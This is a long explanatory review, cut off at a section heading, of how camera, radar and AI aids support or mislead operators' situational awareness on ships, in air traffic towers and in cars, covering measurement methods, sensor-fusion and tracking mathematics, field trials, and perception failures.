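# AI and Computer Vision as Aids to Situational Awareness: Benefits, Failures and Over-Reliance

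## Situational awareness and the kinds of aid

Situational awareness is a person's understanding of what is around them in a changing situation, what it means and what it will do next. An officer keeping the night watch on a ship's bridge gets this understanding from a radar, a camera system and a window. The radar shows echoes and their distances. The camera system's software detects lights and shapes on the water and draws a labelled box round each. The window shows whatever the officer can make out in the dark. Drivers, air traffic controllers, security staff, baggage screeners and military analysts now similarly have a machine-made picture of the scene alongside their own view.

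The camera system is an AI aid because it uses machine learning (software that derives its rules from examples) to detect, combine, interpret or summarise information for an operator. The operator is the person who uses the aid and remains responsible for the task. Research on operators began in aviation about forty years ago and has since spread to many other fields. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness*, Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) counted 2,860 empirical studies in 11 fields. Driving (600 studies) and health care (572) have overtaken aviation (428).

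### Perception, comprehension, projection

Most of this research uses a model that Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, set out in full in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). The model has three levels: perceiving the things in the surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future.

Suppose the ship is making 12 knots, and at 02:00 an echo appears on the radar three nautical miles off, 40 degrees to the right of the bow. Perception is noticing the echo, the white and red lights in the same direction, and the box that the camera software has drawn around them. Six minutes later the echo is two miles off and still at 40 degrees. Comprehension is putting these facts together. A red light marks a vessel's port side, so the other vessel is crossing from right to left, and a steady bearing with a shrinking distance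 means that the two ships are on a collision course. Projection is working out that they will meet at about 02:18 if neither turns, since the gap closed by one mile in six minutes and two miles remain.

An officer can succeed at one level and fail at the next. They can see the red light but take it for a buoy, or understand that the vessel is crossing but misjudge the time left. Endsley named attention and working memory as the critical limits on situational awareness. Here, the officer may be answering the radio at 02:03, and has to remember the earlier bearing to notice that it has not changed.

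The model does not include the decision itself. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* (2022) explains that this is because a good decision-maker who misunderstands the situation will often choose badly, and one who understands it perfectly may still choose badly for lack of training. When two ships are crossing, for example, the collision rules require the one with the other on her starboard side to keep out of the way. An officer can know everything about the crossing vessel and still turn the wrong way, or misunderstand the situation and pass clear by luck.

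A rival school, which Neville Stanton and colleagues began in 2006, places awareness in the whole system of people and equipment rather than in one person's head. In this account, the radar's stored plot of the other vessel is part of the bridge's awareness, regardless of who has looked at it. This describes modern workplaces well, but it can obscure a practical problem: information elsewhere on the bridge, such as a red light that the lookout saw but did not report, does not help an officer who lacks it. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the US National Academies, therefore treats a team as aware only to the degree that each member has the awareness their job requires.

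An operator who uses an aid must also be aware of the state of the aid itself. According to the National Academies, this includes the system's status, the validity of its data and its confidence in its outputs. For example, salt dried on a camera lens can leave the screen empty when there are vessels nearby, so the officer needs to know whether the lens is clear.

### Ways of measuring awareness

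Researchers cannot observe awareness directly, so they use instruments to infer it. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) found 38 such instruments across 14 systematic reviews. Three of them appear very often in studies of aids.

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the researcher stops a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the screens, and asks questions at all three levels of situational awareness: where the nearest vessel is, which way it is crossing, and whether it will pass within half a mile. The researcher compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. Most SAGAT results come from simulators because the task has to stop, which is not possible on a real ship at night.

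With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rate their own awareness after a task. The method costs very little and can be used anywhere, but people do not know what they have missed. Officers have no reason to lower their ratings for a vessel they never noticed, and they may raise them because the watch passed without trouble. Most studies that used SART alongside a question-based measure found no significant correlation between the two, which Endsley attributes to SART ratings reflecting confidence and workload.

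In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), participants answer questions one at a time while they continue the task with the displays visible. Answers are scored for accuracy and speed, because someone who already knows the answer, or knows where to look, should reply faster. Answering the questions adds work, and six of the 15 studies that checked found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload. Participants may also delay answering until they are less busy, so the method can undersample the moments when awareness is under most strain.

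Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared the two question-based methods by how often each detected a difference that researchers had expected to find. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that had followed the procedure as designed. SPAM's rate was 64%. This comparison assumes that the expected differences were real. Moens and colleagues also recommend SAGAT as the best current practice, but their recommendation is less independent than it looks, because much of the validity evidence available to them comes from two reviews by Endsley, who devised SAGAT. As Salmon points out in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, researchers generally build a measure around one model. SAGAT is based on the three levels, so someone who rejects them has little reason to accept its scores.

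### Does the concept explain performance?

Endsley's 2021 review also reported that awareness predicts how well people perform, and the National Academies cite the review as finding this in 47 studies. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) re-examined the underlying papers and objected to the method. Endsley had counted a paper as fully supporting this link if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was statistically significant, however many others were not. She had also calculated the average correlation from only the significant and nearly significant ones.

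The typical paper reported several correlations from about 24 participants. With so few people, only a fairly large correlation can reach significance, so an average of the significant ones is bound to be high. Using all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers, Bakdash and colleagues got an average of 0.29, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The filtered average had been 0.46, an overestimate of 56%.

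In a later, larger analysis, Bakdash and colleagues (2022) gathered 678 correlations between situation awareness and performance from 77 papers. They found a mean of 0.26, with a plausible range for individual effects from −0.15 to 0.60. Squaring the mean shows that about 7% of the variation in performance is associated with variation in awareness scores. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a positive association and described it as moderate. The relation is therefore modest and varies a great deal from task to task. It also doesn't establish that better awareness causes better performance, since an officer with a quiet watch may well score higher on both.

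A more basic objection is that the concept only names what it should explain. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that human factors research tends to replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, and that the resulting explanations are hard to disprove. Their main example was complacency, but "loss of situational awareness" in an accident report is open to the same criticism. If the only evidence for the loss is that the crew missed the other ship, the phrase adds nothing to that fact. Defenders reply that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance. SAGAT does seem to do this, since an officer can answer every question correctly and still turn too late. This reply is much weaker for accident reports than for experiments, because nobody paused events before the accident to test what the crew knew.

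A higher awareness score is therefore weak evidence that an aid makes the work safer. Counts of missed vessels, late turns and near-collisions are better evidence when a study reports them.

### Four stages at which a machine can help

Automation is older and broader than AI. *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines it as a device or system independently doing something a person used to do. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts such systems by the part of the job they take over. The four stages below come from that paper, and each is followed by an example of an aid in use today.

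- Acquiring information. The system senses the surroundings, or sorts and highlights what the sensors deliver. In perimeter security, a motorised camera swings towards movement along a fence and zooms in.
- Analysing information. The system combines or interprets the data, or predicts from them. In military intelligence, software labels the vehicles in a satellite image and counts them.
- Choosing an action. The system proposes what to do. In air traffic control, an arrival manager suggests the order in which aircraft should land.
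- Acting. The system carries the choice out. In a car with partial driving automation, it steers and controls speed while the driver must supervise it constantly.

Each stage can be automated to any degree, from not at all to fully. A system that helps to choose an action might list several possible turns, recommend one of them, or start a turn unless the officer vetoes it. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers decide which stages to automate, and how far, by first considering how automation affects people's workload, situational awareness and complacency, and whether it causes their skills to decay.

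One bridge can have all four kinds of aid. The camera software draws a box around a light. Another program combines the camera and radar measurements into a single estimate of the other vessel's position and motion (sensor fusion) and calculates the meeting time of 02:18. A display recommends a turn to starboard, and the autopilot makes the turn. The stages overlap, since labelling a box "vessel" already involves some interpretation, but they still correspond usefully to Endsley's levels. Aids that acquire information affect perception, and aids that analyse it affect comprehension and projection. The last two kinds take over the decision and the action, which her model leaves out. An officer who doubts a box can check it by looking out of the window, but has less time to do so once the autopilot has begun to turn.

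### Complacency, bias and reliance

An aid that is usually right changes how people behave around it, and the terms for this are easy to mix up.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant. For example, after three weeks in which the camera software has boxed every vessel, a ship's officer might look out of the window only twice an hour, even though the software is known to miss small boats in rain. The failure rate matters because it can be sensible to check a nearly perfect system only rarely. A single missed boat does not prove that the officer was complacent. Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint still applies unless there is a standard for how much checking would have been enough.

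Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. For example, a ship's officer sees a light whose bearing is changing in a way that no anchored object's could, but still accepts the screen's label of "buoy".

The resulting mistakes take two forms. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, an unlit fishing boat gives a faint radar echo, but the camera software draws no box around it and the officer never investigates the echo. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the aid, as when the software marks a reflection as a vessel and the officer turns to avoid it, even though neither the radar nor the view from the window shows a vessel.

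*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention, much like the conditions on a bridge at night. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias led to errors of both omission and commission, in teams as well as in individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it in the studies reviewed. Most of the experiments used automation that predates today's machine learning, but operators now face a similar situation because the system is right often enough that checking it feels like wasted effort.

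Reliance is what the operator does with the aid. Over-reliance is depending on it where it is wrong or cannot do the task, as when a driver leaves the steering to the car through roadworks that have no lane markings. Under-reliance is ignoring the aid where it is right. A baggage screener who has opened a dozen harmless bags that morning because the software marked them may wave through the next marked bag, which contains a knife. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that the agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An officer alone on the bridge with three vessels to watch may rely on a camera system he does not much trust, because he cannot look everywhere. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot show whether an operator's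 trust matches the aid's reliability in a particular situation (trust calibration), or what the operator will do when the aid is wrong.

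## How sensor data becomes a picture of the situation

How far an officer can safely rely on a camera system depends on how the system produces its picture. Suppose a small fishing boat with no transponder lies about 1,000 m ahead on a dark night. Before the officer's screen can show a labelled box and a distance, software has to find the boat in the image, combine the camera's measurements with the radar's, track the boat and calculate where it is heading. An error at any of these steps carries over into the later ones.

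### From image to boxes

A digital camera outputs each frame as a grid of numbers. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for ships whose camera has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Each pixel has a red, green and blue value, so one frame contains about 6.2 million numbers. An object detector (software that finds and labels things in images) has to reduce these numbers to a short list of objects.

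Modern detectors are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations with adjustable weights. A common type, the convolutional network, passes small filters over the image. Filters in the early layers respond to edges and patches of contrast, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns, such as a hull or a mast. The network learns these patterns, called features, during training, when an algorithm compares the network's output with boxes that people have drawn on thousands of images and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. A detector trained on everyday photographs can miss ships that are very small or lie at an unusual angle, so Liu and colleagues further trained YOLO11n, a small general-purpose detector, on pictures of ships.

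For each object it finds, the detector outputs the corners of a box, a class such as "vessel" or "buoy", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, which should express how likely the output is to be right. (Whether boxes with a score of 0.8 really are right 80% of the time is a separate question.)

Detectors often put several boxes on the same boat. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other box of the same class that overlaps it too much. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes measure 100 by 40 pixels and one sits 20 pixels to the side of the other, they share 3,200 square pixels and cover 4,800, which gives 0.67. With a limit of 0.5, the software deletes the box with the lower score. It would do the same if the boxes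 belonged to two fishing boats, one almost behind the other, so in a crowded anchorage this step can remove the boxes of real vessels. Some newer detectors learn to produce a single box per object and skip this step.

### What each sensor measures

A detection box around a boat gives its direction accurately but its distance poorly. The camera that Liu and colleagues used is 12.5 m up and covers about 63 degrees horizontally. Near the middle of its image, one pixel spans about 0.04 degrees, or 64 cm at a distance of 1,000 m. Software can estimate distance from a single camera by measuring how far below the horizon the boat's waterline appears. From 12.5 m up, the waterlines of boats at 1,000 m and 1,090 m appear less than two pixels apart. The ship's roll moves the image by far more than that, and a small error in correcting for the roll causes a large error in distance.

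Other sensors have different strengths. Radar times the echo of a radio pulse, and lidar does the same with laser light. A thermal camera records heat instead of visible light. An automatic identification system (AIS) transponder broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio.

| Sensor | Measures well | Measures badly |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight camera | Direction, appearance, the colour of lights and buoys | Distance; most things in darkness, fog or glare |
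| Thermal camera | Objects warmer or colder than the water, by day or night | Colour, distance, fine detail |
| Marine radar | Distance over many miles, in darkness, with or without a transponder on the other vessel | Small wooden or plastic boats, objects among waves or heavy rain, exact direction |
| Lidar | Distance and shape at close range | Distant objects; anything in fog or spray |
| AIS | Identity, position, course and speed | Vessels with no working transponder; changes between broadcasts |

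Liu and colleagues put the useful range of lidar at 100 to 200 m, so it can help a ship to dock but is of little use for seeing ships several miles off. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) describes a system that combines lidar and camera data to find free berths. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Electronic Outlook 2019* (2019) found that thermal cameras showed objects equally well by day and by night, but it recommended colour cameras alongside them because an officer needs colour to tell a port light from a starboard one.

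### Combining two measurements

Sensor fusion gives each measurement a weight that depends on its expected error. Suppose the radar measures the fishing boat's range as 1,000 m with a standard deviation (the typical size of its error) of 20 m, and the camera measures it as 1,090 m with a standard deviation of 60 m. If the errors are independent, the best weighted average uses the inverse of each variance, which is the standard deviation squared:

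$$\hat r=\frac{r_1/\sigma_1^2+r_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2},\qquad \hat\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two ranges, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their standard deviations. The camera's standard deviation is three times the radar's, so its variance is nine times as large and its reading gets a tenth of the weight. The combined range is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,090 = 1,009 m, with a standard deviation of 19 m. For bearing, if the standard deviation is 0.1 degrees for the camera and 1 degree for the radar, the camera gets 99% of the weight. The combined estimate takes its distance mostly from the radar and its direction almost entirely from the camera, and it is more precise than either sensor's estimate alone.

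However, the 19 m figure is too low if the two readings share an error, for example because both carry the same wrong time stamp or because the installer calibrated the camera's distances against the same radar. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the weighted average has a standard deviation of about 22 m, which is worse than using the radar alone, but the software still reports 19 m. Errors can also be shared between frames. If a camera's slight tilt goes uncorrected, every frame has the same bias, and software that treats 100 frames as independent measurements will report an uncertainty ten times too small.

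The result is worse still if the sensors detected different objects. For example, the radar echo might have come from the fishing boat, while the camera's box surrounds an unlit barge 90 m behind it. The average then shows one vessel at 1,009 m, and the barge is missing from the picture. The reported standard deviation would be 19 m even if the camera's range had been 1,500 m, because the formula uses only the expected errors, not the difference between the readings.

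Weights should also change with distance, because a radar beam widens as it travels and its position error grows, while the error in an AIS position stays about the same. Liu and colleagues therefore increase the radar's variance with the square of the distance, and they write that their system relies more on radar for close vessels and more on AIS for distant ones. But with the constants in their paper, the radar's variance is 8,100 times that of AIS even at zero distance, so the AIS position gets more than 99.9% of the weight at every distance. Unless the constants are misprinted, the fused position is practically a copy of the one the other ship broadcasts, including any error in it.

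### Matching measurements to objects

Software has to work out which measurements belong to the same vessel before it averages them. Liu and colleagues do this for AIS and radar by comparing latitude, longitude, speed and course. They divide each difference by its expected error, and then combine the four results into a single number, the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k\left(\frac{\Delta_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2}$$

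Each $\Delta_k$ is one of the differences and $\sigma_k$ is its standard deviation. The system rules out any pair for which $D$ exceeds 3, a step called gating. In the fishing-boat example, the two ranges differ by 90 m, and the standard deviation of that difference is $\sqrt{20^2+60^2}$, or 63 m. $D$ is therefore about 1.4, and the boat and the barge would pass as one object. Gating thus removes clearly wrong matches but cannot reliably separate vessels that are close together.

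Several pairs of tracks and detections often pass the gate at once. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the set of one-to-one matches with the smallest total distance. Suppose track A is at a distance of 0.5 from detection 1 and 0.8 from detection 2, while track B is at 0.6 from detection 1 and 2.5 from detection 2. Taking the closest pair first would match A with 1 and leave B with 2, for a total of 3.0. The algorithm instead matches A with 2 and B with 1, for a total of 1.4.

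Liu and colleagues match camera boxes to the combined AIS and radar positions in the same way, using both bearing and distance because two ships can lie in almost the same direction. A match puts a ship's name and speed beside a box, so a false match labels the wrong ship. The team tested the system on 135 minutes of recordings from waters around Zhoushan in China, with different matching settings for open water, narrow channels and ports. They checked the combined positions against a GPS logger on a single ferry, which is limited evidence of accuracy for other kinds of vessel.

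### Following an object over time

A track is the system's running estimate of one object's position and motion. The standard way to maintain a track is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. It alternates between predicting where the object will be and correcting the prediction with a new measurement. The prediction step is:

$$\hat x^-=F\hat x,\qquad P^-=FPF^\top+Q$$

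The estimate $\hat x$ contains the boat's position and velocity, and $P$ describes how uncertain they are. The matrix $F$ moves the estimate forward in time, typically by adding velocity multiplied by elapsed time to the old position. $Q$ adds uncertainty for whatever this simple motion leaves out, such as a turn. The minus sign marks a value that the filter has predicted but not yet corrected. When a measurement $z$ arrives, the filter updates:

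$$K=P^-H^\top(HP^-H^\top+R)^{-1}$$

$$\hat x=\hat x^-+K(z-H\hat x^-),\qquad P=(I-KH)P^-$$

$H$ converts the predicted position and velocity into the reading the sensor should give, and $R$ is the variance of the sensor's error. The difference $z-H\hat x^-$ is the gap between the actual reading and the expected one. The gain $K$ sets how much that gap changes the estimate, and $I$ is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

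Suppose the filter predicts a range of 1,000 m with a standard deviation of 20 m, and the camera then measures 1,090 m with a standard deviation of 60 m. $K$ is 400/(400 + 3,600), or 0.1, so the new estimate is 1,000 + 0.1 × 90 = 1,009 m, with a standard deviation of 19 m. This is the same calculation as in the fusion example, with the prediction replacing the radar reading, and it also assumes independent errors and correct matching.

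Those assumptions affect what the display shows. If $Q$ is too small, the filter gives new measurements little weight, and the track continues straight for a while after the boat turns. When detections stop, the filter can only repeat the prediction step. The symbol keeps moving on the screen until the software deletes the track, even though no sensor has detected the boat for several seconds.

Losing one of two sources can also make a track jump. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues blend the remaining sensor's reading with an extrapolation of the old track, and reduce the extrapolation's weight exponentially over time. The smoother track is easier to follow, but a jump can also show the officer that a sensor has dropped out. Without it, the officer needs another way to see which sensors currently support the track.

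### Projecting a close approach

With a position and a velocity for each vessel, software can calculate their closest point of approach. Let $r$ be the other vessel's position relative to the ship, and $v$ its relative velocity. If neither vessel changes course or speed, the time until they are closest and their distance at that time are:

$$t^*=-\frac{r\cdot v}{|v|^2},\qquad d^*=|r+vt^*|$$

Suppose the fishing boat is 1,000 m ahead and 200 m to the right, so $r$ is (1,000, 200) m, and its relative velocity is (−5, −0.5) m/s. Then $r\cdot v$ is −5,100 and $|v|^2$ is 25.25, so the closest approach comes after 202 seconds. At that time the boat is about 10 m behind the ship's reference point and 99 m to the right, so the miss distance is about 100 m.

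This result is sensitive to the sideways velocity. If the true value is −1 m/s instead of −0.5, a difference of about one knot, the vessels collide after 200 seconds instead of passing 100 m apart. If it is zero, they pass 200 m apart. The filter estimates this velocity from a series of imperfect positions, so a display that shows "100 m" without a margin of error makes the figure look more certain than it is.

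The last step is to show all this to the officer. One approach is augmented reality, in which software draws names, speeds and warnings over live video. According to *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, the Japanese marine electronics company Furuno pioneered a system that adds AIS data to the camera view.

### How early to combine the data

In the fishing-boat example, the system combined measurements that each sensor's software had already extracted. A system can instead combine the raw data. A wooden boat may produce a faint radar echo and a faint warm patch in the thermal image, each too weak to count as a detection. Software with access to both can add up the evidence and find the boat. This requires aligning the sensors very precisely in space and time, transferring a lot of data, and reading raw radar signals, which an older radar may not provide.

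Another option is to combine learned features. A neural network processes each sensor's data separately for a few layers, then merges the results before it detects any objects. Some systems for cars place camera and lidar features on a shared overhead map of the scene. This approach preserves much of the faint evidence, and training can compensate for small misalignments between sensors. However, training requires many matched recordings, and engineers may struggle to trace a wrong detection to one sensor.

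Combining finished tracks is simpler. A shipowner can add a camera to an existing radar, and the officer can more easily check the aid, because disagreements between the radar's track and the camera's box stay visible unless the designer hides them. But if no sensor's software has detected a boat, combining the tracks cannot recover it. Tracks of the same boat also tend to share errors, because their filters usually all assume steady motion.

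### Lookout systems at sea

Many ships already carry products of this kind. *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance* (Schmid, Portier and Herrmann, 2024) describes a 2023 survey of 26 camera systems for ships by the German maritime agency, BSH, which found that 15 included AI object detection. There were no independent comparisons of the devices, so BSH relied mostly on product descriptions, which it warned might be biased.

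BSH also tested systems at sea in the German Bight in 2023 and 2024. In one test, an observer could hardly make out a buoy even while watching the screen continuously, which supports using software that highlights possible objects. But waves, rain and spray sometimes hid or weakened the light on a man-overboard device. BSH concluded that the systems' classification of objects was "not yet reliable", although their indications could still help to close the gap between radar and the view from the window. The findings were mainly observations by people on board, without counts of hits and misses. A person in the water is especially hard to detect because, as marineforum reports, the body often fills only a few pixels and systems cannot always distinguish it from interference.

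According to SWZ|Maritime's *LR assesses AI navigation tech in live trial* (2026), an assessor from Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, joined a container ship for a five-day Mediterranean voyage to test a system from Orca AI. The trial covered 739 targets in 98 observations, 63% of them in congested conditions. The reported precision was 94% (the share of detections that were real), and the reported recall was 98.6% (the share of real objects detected).

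The reported figures are inconsistent. SWZ|Maritime gives 635 correct detections out of 739 targets, or 86%. With 635 correct detections, the reported precision and recall would imply about 41 false detections and nine missed objects, which makes 685 cases and leaves 54 of the 739 unexplained. The assessors determined which objects were present partly from Orca AI's own screen and recordings, along with radar, AIS and their own eyes. An object that all of these missed would not count as a miss, so the true recall may be lower than reported.

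Orca AI's *Lloyd's Register live trial confirms AI detection gains at sea* describes one clear benefit from the trial. A small, unlit wooden boat had drifted from its mooring at night, and the officer first learned of it from the thermal camera's detection. The officer then adjusted course and reported the boat to the local authorities. This is a vendor's account of a single case, but the boat is the sort of object that AIS cannot show and radar may miss.

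Regulators have not yet decided how well such a system must perform. According to BSH, the existing standard for ships' night-vision equipment requires a human observer to detect a specified target nine times out of ten under voyage conditions. This tests the person and the equipment together, whereas precision and recall measure only the software. In 2024, BSH expected the International Maritime Organization to discuss acceptable scores for these measures later.

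### Remote air traffic towers

Remote towers, which the FAA now calls digital towers, replace the view from a control tower with video. Cameras at the airfield send a 360-degree picture to a room that may be many miles away. Europe adopted them earlier than the United States, and AIN (2026) reports that a centre in Norway manages more than a dozen airfields. AVweb's *Digital Towers Operational at Two Airports* reports that the FAA issued its first design approval in September 2026, to the company Frequentis. Digital towers now operate at airports in Bartow, Florida, and Kenai, Alaska, under the FAA programme.

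A remote tower may not contain an AI aid, since the main requirement is that the controller can see. The FAA's *Remote Tower Systems Minimum Functional and Performance Requirements for Non-Federal Applications* (2024), a draft, allows only visible-light cameras for the required view and sets a minimum of 25 frames per second. The picture may lag behind events by up to one second, during which a light aircraft landing at 65 knots travels about 33 m. The draft distinguishes between detecting an object, recognising its general class and identifying it individually. Manufacturers define the distances at which a controller can do each of these on the main display. The tests assume clear daylight with at least 10 km of visibility, so these distances may not hold at dusk or in haze.

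Automation can be added to remote tower cameras. The European standard *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standard for Remote Tower Optical Systems* (EUROCAE, 2023) covers optional software that marks moving objects, cameras that follow them automatically and data from non-optical sensors. SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic research, has developed a way to combine cameras with position broadcasts from aircraft and with receivers that locate an aircraft from the arrival times of its signals. Fully automatic detection is harder. In *Low altitude low cost networkable virtual control tower*, Bair, Adelmann and colleagues reported good overall results from tests of a system for tracking aircraft and drones, but concluded that real-time automated detection needed further refinement.

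Official evaluations of whole remote towers have had mixed results. The FAA (2023) judged a system at Leesburg, Virginia, operationally viable in 2021, but only for airports in a similar class of airspace with a single runway no longer than 5,500 feet. Four weeks of tests at Fort Collins, Colorado, in which the remote system was not used to control traffic, revealed multiple deficiencies. The agency found no difference in efficiency between remote and conventional towers. Because it had so little safety data, it lowered its estimate of the safety benefit slightly until more became available.

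These results concern the view and the service, and don't show whether controllers understand more or less with automatic tracking. Research on security systems has the same gap. *State-of-the-Art in Human-Centric Studies* (Salmela, Okkonen and Heikkiniemi, 2025) examined 135 articles that had passed a first screening and excluded 95 because they assessed the AI model but not how people's interaction with it affected their awareness. A detector's recall limits what an aid can point out, but the operator still has to notice the box and understand it.

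### Models that describe the scene

A newer layer is the vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text together that can describe a scene or answer questions about it. An ordinary detector might put a box round a flag on a buoy, while a vision-language model could add a note that the flag means there is a diver below and the ship should keep clear.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) tested this ability on 40 maritime scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person overboard, a fire and a custom sign. Another language model, a version of GPT-5, scored each answer against a short human-written description of the hazard, its implications and a safe response. Most models did well on fires and signs. Their scores varied much more on diver's flags and people overboard, which are often small in the image and are among the most urgent things to recognise for a ship.

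In the low-scoring answers, the models had mostly missed or misread the hazard. These answers averaged 0.16 for identifying the hazard and 0.18 for its implications, but 0.33 for the recommended action. The action score was probably higher because "slow down and keep clear" suits many situations, so a model can give sensible advice without having recognised the person in the water. Sensible advice therefore doesn't show an officer that the description behind it is right. Every scene in this experiment contained a hazard, so the results cannot show how often the models would report one on an ordinary watch.

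A written summary is also harder to check than a set of boxes. If a detector misses one of four fishing boats, the officer can see on the video that one has no box, but the sentence "three fishing boats ahead" doesn't show that a boat was missed. Response time also matters, and *Foundation models on the bridge* measured it alongside each model's score. A slow model might take ten seconds to describe the boat in the earlier example, and the boat would come 50 m closer in that time.

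Newer models may do better on these scenes, but suitable tests are still scarce. *Evaluation of Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Coastal Environments* (2026) notes that many influential image collections mainly show scenes on land. LaRS, a maritime collection, labels boats and people in the water but not piers or wharves. *MarineEval* (Wong, To and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models on 2,000 image-based questions, a much larger test than 40 scenes, but it focused on marine research. A model that can answer such questions may still overlook an unlit boat.

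## Where machine perception fails and whether it notices

When a detector misses an unlit boat, the officer's screen shows open water. Other failures display an incorrect box or symbol that looks the same as a correct one. At night, the officer may learn of either kind of failure only if the system detects it and gives a warning.

### Glare, fog and dust

Fog scatters the light travelling from an object to the camera and mixes in light from elsewhere, so distant objects fade to grey. In uniform fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance:

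$$C(d)=C_0\,e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $C_0$ is the object's contrast with its background at close range, $d$ is the distance and $\beta$ describes how thick the fog is. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the light gets through, which makes $\beta$ about 3 divided by the visibility. If the visibility is 300 m, a stopped lorry keeps 37% of its contrast at 100 m and 14% at 200 m. Airborne dust has a similar effect.

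Glare also destroys information, because each pixel can record brightness only up to a maximum and a low sun pushes many pixels to that maximum. If a white van and the sky behind it both reach it, they have the same value in the image, and no later processing can separate them. A shorter exposure can preserve detail in the bright part of the picture, but it darkens the rest.

In both cases, the object disappears from the display with no sign that anything is missing. A car's screen may still show crisp lane lines with an empty lane between them, because the markings just in front of the car remain visible. The driver can see the fog through the windscreen, but may not realise that the sun is hitting a camera at a worse angle than it hits their own eyes.

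Robustness benchmarks measure how many more objects a detector misses when researchers add artificial fog, glare or noise to labelled images at several strengths. Artificial fog is repeatable, but it can leave out real complications such as droplets on the lens. The increase in missed objects also doesn't show whether the system gave any sign of trouble, which needs a separate test.

### Unfamiliar, small and hidden objects

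A detector can only use the classes it learned in training. Suppose a classifier has three, "vessel", "buoy" and "open water", and the camera picks up a drifting shipping container. Many classifiers turn their raw scores $z$ into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the container gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 1, softmax gives "vessel" a probability of 0.91. Raw scores of 1, −2 and −2 also give 0.91, although the support for every class is much weaker, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The 0.91 therefore means only that the container resembles a vessel more than it resembles the alternatives, and the resemblance may still be weak. Some detectors avoid this problem by scoring each class separately, but they can still give a high score to a strange object that shares a few features with a familiar one.

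The officer then sees either nothing or a box labelled "vessel" with high confidence. The label matters because a vessel, unlike a container, may show lights, answer the radio or turn away.

Detectors can miss small or distant objects for a simpler reason: the objects cover too few pixels. In the ship camera described earlier, one pixel covers about 64 cm at 1,000 m, so a boat 6 m long is about nine pixels wide at that distance and three at 3,000 m. Many detectors also shrink the image before processing it, and reducing it from 1,920 to 640 pixels across leaves the nearer boat only three pixels wide. On the display, the box around such an object tends to flicker or appear late.

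Detection systems also display partly hidden objects late. When a child steps out from behind a parked van, the first frames contain only a head and a shoulder, and the detector's score may be too low for the system to display the child until more of the body is in view. A car at 30 mph covers about 13 m in each second of that delay.

### Stationary objects and radar

Radar can measure how fast an object is approaching from the change in frequency of its echo. For a car travelling at speed $v$, a stationary object at an angle $\theta$ from the direction of travel approaches at $v\cos\theta$. At 30 m/s, a stopped lorry, an overhead sign and a metal barrier far ahead all approach at almost 30 m/s. A car ahead travelling at 25 m/s approaches at only 5 m/s, so it stands out from the stationary background.

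Direction could distinguish the lorry from the sign, but many car radars measure it coarsely. A beam 4 degrees wide covers about 10 m at a distance of 150 m, enough to include several lanes or a bridge over the road. Because a car that braked for every such echo would brake for bridges, designers have often made the software ignore objects it has never recorded moving, or wait for a camera to confirm them. The driver then sees no symbol for the lorry, even though the radar received a strong echo from it.

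Stopped vehicles remain a hazard for partial driving automation, as in two fatal crashes of Fords using BlueCruise in 2024. Removing radar does not eliminate the hazard. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that five years ago US regulators began investigating Teslas that hit parked emergency vehicles. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and struck a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with the car's driving system engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that the system was active or that the cameras had trouble with the scene, so it is not yet clear whether machine perception failed.

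### Wrong matches, old records and deception

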